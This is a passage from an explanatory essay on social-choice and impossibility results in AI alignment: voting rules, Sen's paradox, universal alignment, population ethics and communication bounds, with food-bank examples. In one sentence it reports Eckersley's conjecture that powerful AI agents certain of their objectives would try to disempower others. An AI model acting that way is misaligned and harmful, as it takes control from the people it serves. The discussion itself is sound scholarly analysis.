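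Mishra is on firmer ground in saying that no rule is uniquely right. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | ABC | ACB | BCA | CAB | CBA |

C wins under the Borda rule, with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. A wins under instant-runoff voting, which eliminates C and leaves A ahead of B by 12 votes to 11. The majorities form a cycle, and B wins under ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority, A's win over B. Two companies that hired the same annotators but used different voting rules could therefore train models that give different answers. Mishra recommends that developers state their voting rule in the model card, a document that describes a model. This seems sensible whether or not one accepts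 the argument from Arrow's theorem.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Mishra's other argument, which uses a theorem Amartya Sen published in 1970, is harder to answer. Suppose the food bank's chatbot can put a crude joke in its weekly message to Dora, put it in the message to Eli, or leave it out.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | no joke | joke to Dora | joke to Eli |
| Eli | joke to Dora | joke to Eli | no joke |

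Dora dislikes crude jokes, but dislikes even more the thought of Eli enjoying one. Eli would enjoy a crude joke, but would enjoy Dora's embarrassment more.

Suppose a chatbot can send a joke to Dora, to Eli or to nobody, and each of them should have the final say over what they read. Dora would rather nobody got the joke than get it herself, so the chatbot should not send it to her. Eli would rather get it than have nobody get it, so the chatbot should not leave it out. That leaves sending it to Eli, but both of them would prefer it to go to Dora. Sen proved that no rule covering all possible preferences can always respect unanimous preferences and also give two people the final say over one private matter each.

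The theorem does not assume independence or a transitive ranking, so it still applies when a system only has to pick one outcome. Tossing a coin does not help, because every outcome the coin could select breaks one of the requirements.

The theorem is correct, but Mishra's example, about three statements on whether a political party is fascist, does not produce this contradiction. With the rankings given, choosing the statement that the party is not fascist violates neither person's rights nor any unanimous preference.

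A chatbot that writes to each person separately can respect both people's rights by sending the joke only to Eli. It then ignores their shared wish that Dora get it instead. This is a loss only if one person's wishes about another's private messages should count, which is a question of values.

Mishra infers that any AI agent trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect, and recommends building models for particular groups. But Sen's theorem shows only that each rule fails for some combination of preferences, and real users may not have such a combination. Sen's paradox can also arise with only two people, so building for a smaller group does not guarantee avoiding it.

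### Answers that every group accepts

Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, set a stricter standard. In their model, each group judges every action in a given context as acceptable or unacceptable, and a system is universally aligned if it takes only actions that all groups accept. They assume that each group's judgements are consistent, that at least two groups disagree about some action, and that the system cannot refuse to answer. They conclude that no system can satisfy everyone.

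Besides these assumptions, the argument requires a case in which no action is acceptable to everyone. Suppose one group accepts plans A and B, and another accepts B and C. They disagree about A and C, but the software can satisfy both by choosing B. If no action is acceptable to everyone, the conclusion follows directly, and there is little need for a theorem to prove it.

How often such cases arise is a factual question. Ordinary comparisons are not enough to answer it, because an annotator who prefers A to B may accept both answers or neither. Habib and colleagues recommend asking people which answers they accept and which they would veto, so that developers can see where a shared answer exists.

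They also argue that trying to please everyone can produce a system aligned with nobody. Suppose each group values its own favourite action at 1 and every other action at 0.2, and needs an average value of at least 0.5. If the system chooses each group's favourite with equal probability, two groups get an average of 0.6 each, which meets the threshold. Three groups get only 0.47 each, and the average falls further as more groups are added. A compromise action that every group valued at 0.6 would satisfy any number of groups, but their assumptions exclude it.

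The equal chances are a further assumption. Habib and colleagues derive them from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers only rules that do not use chance. In this example every action has the same total value, so maximising the total does not favour an equal lottery over always choosing one group's favourite.

Personalised answers avoid the conflict when each group cares only about the answers it receives. A group that objects to what other groups receive will still be dissatisfied, as in Sen's paradox.

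### Ranking whole populations

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, partly because they may be able to compare different people's preferences. He is more concerned about theorems in population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The simplest one he describes is by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. It shows that no complete ranking of populations meets these four conditions, other things being equal:

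- Quality: some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- Dominance addition: raising everyone's welfare and adding people with positive welfare does not make a population worse.
- Inequality aversion: if enough badly off people join a well-off group, it is at least as good for everyone to have the same welfare, at any chosen level between the two.
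- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is better.

Suppose a welfare of 100 is very high, a welfare of 1 to 3 is very low, and the population in the quality condition is a million people at 100.

| Population | Compared with the row above | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| P: a million people at 100 | – | – |
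| Q: the same people at 101, plus a vast number at 1 | at least as good | dominance addition |
| R: as many people as in Q, all at 2 | at least as good | inequality aversion |
| S: as many people as in R, all at 3 | better | egalitarian dominance |

S is therefore better than P. But the quality condition makes P at least as good as S, which is a contradiction.

Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not use an objective that ranks every outcome. Learning the objective from human feedback does not solve the problem, because a learned ranking must also violate one of the conditions. He proposes making the objective uncertain instead.

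One response to the contradiction is to leave some outcomes unranked. At least two of the four comparisons must then stay open, because any three together contradict the fourth. Another response is to give each possible ranking a probability. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating each condition add up to at least 100 per cent, and at least one of them must be 25 per cent or more.

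The theorem matters little for a food bank, whose weekly plan hardly affects how many people will exist. The software needs to rank only the available plans. Eckersley replies that the same tensions already affect smaller decisions, such as those of a medical system that must weigh patients' length of life, quality of life and fertility.

Eckersley suggests that an uncertain system take the option most likely to be best if that option has a clear lead, and otherwise ask a person. But that person faces the same conflict. If the system instead averaged scores across the possible rankings, it would again have a single complete ranking. Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents certain of their open-ended objectives would almost always try to disempower others, while those uncertain of their objectives would do so only to agents that threatened a wide range of objectives.

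Some philosophers would instead reject the quality condition and accept that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree about it. More data about people's welfare would not settle that dispute.

### The cost of reaching agreement

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) analyses how much communication alignment requires. The model has *N* agents, some human and some AI, and *M* objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a value from 0 to 1. The agents have different information and beliefs about the state of the world, and they exchange messages. They agree when, on every objective, any two agents' estimates differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

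Nayebi proves that, in the worst case, every method needs at least a constant times

*M* × *N*² × log(1/ε) bits.

This holds even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that developers must settle on a small set of objectives.

The bound itself can be small. With 10 agents, 1,000 objectives and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 660,000 bits if the constant is 1 and the logarithm has base 2. That is 83 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Doubling the objectives doubles the bound, so it grows exponentially only if the number of objectives or agents does. A separate objective for every subset of 100 pantries would mean about 10<sup>30</sup> objectives, but hardly anyone's values need such a list. The bound's growth with the square of the number of agents may also overstate the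 communication needed, since a coordinator who collected all the estimates and sent back a summary might save many messages.

Training already supplies a lot of information. A reader discussing Nayebi's post *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* pointed out that 30 trillion tokens, the pieces of text that models learn from, carry about 10<sup>15</sup> bits, though not all of those bits concern human values.

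Agents with limited computing power may need far more steps to agree. Even for two such agents who start with the same beliefs and need only rough agreement on one objective, Nayebi's guarantee allows a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper limit for one method, so agreement could be faster. Rare events are a better-established obstacle. If two agents' beliefs differ by one part in a million, methods that learn by sampling may need about a million samples before the agents exchange their first message. A system can look safe in every case people have checked and still fail in one they missed, just as a search can miss a hidden peak. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating oversight on the most dangerous cases.

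The model also leaves out conflicts of values. All the agents estimate the same objectives, so they can disagree only about facts. Dora and Fay might agree exactly on how much food each plan delivers and how evenly the food is shared, but still rank the plans differently. Under Nayebi's bound, they would count as fully agreed. The model also requires agreement on every objective, while a food bank only needs agreement on what to do. Nayebi notes that the model can cover this case if the agents are asked only which action is best.

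### Choosing a rule deliberately

Combining conflicting values still requires a procedure. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers who collect feedback from several people already combine it, often without saying how. They want developers to use social choice theory to decide whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the answers.

In one proposed design, a jury ranks several answers to each prompt, an explicit voting rule combines the rankings into one, and the reward model learns from the result. Another design trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. Developers then use it to simulate ratings from a representative sample of the people affected, and combine them. This could compensate when a group has supplied few comparisons, but the predictions might only reproduce stereotypes of that group.

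Some rules choose several answers, which the system can present as a list. On a disputed political question, groups that would reject each other's answers might all accept a fair list of them. Conitzer and colleagues also consider building separate systems for groups that disagree strongly. They warn that these systems might conflict with each other and that a government may need one system for the whole country.

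According to *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025), a common way to get around Arrow's theorem is to fall back on the Pareto front. For Dora, Eli and Fay, that would not rule out any of the three plans.

Social choice theory does not determine which rule to use either. Conitzer and colleagues ask, for example, whether experienced evaluators should count for more than others, which would violate the usual democratic requirement of equal treatment. Evidence can show whether experienced evaluators make fewer factual mistakes, but not whether their tastes deserve more weight.

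### Whether preferences are the right target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the starting point of most of this work. As *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) explains, they identify three assumptions behind the usual approach: that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and that aligning AI with preference data is a sound way to make it safe.

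If preferences represent values badly, even a perfect voting rule would combine the wrong things. One volunteer may rank plan A first because it delivers the most food, and another because it favours a friend's pantry. If both submit the ranking ABC, a rule that uses only rankings cannot treat them differently. Asking for reasons would help, but someone would then have to decide which reasons count. Conitzer and colleagues see a similar danger in correcting people's answers for bias, because developers could use this to remove inconvenient feedback.

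*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a fixed minimum standard of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, above which AI systems could reflect many different values. This standard would rule out some options before any vote, however popular they were. But plans A, B and C may all be honest and lawful, so the committee would still need a way to choose among them. People may also disagree about the minimum, and laws differ between countries.

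*The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin is right, no correct weights for these values exist, so developers cannot find them by collecting more data. A system could leave some options unranked, as with hard choices, but whenever it acts, it still favours one value over another.

Surveys could settle some of the disagreements between the two sides, such as how often groups share an acceptable answer and whether people mind others receiving different ones. Other disagreements would remain even with complete information. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Adding the utilities gives a tie, but multiplying them favours the first answer. Someone who knew every utility exactly would still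 have to decide whether the more equal result was better.
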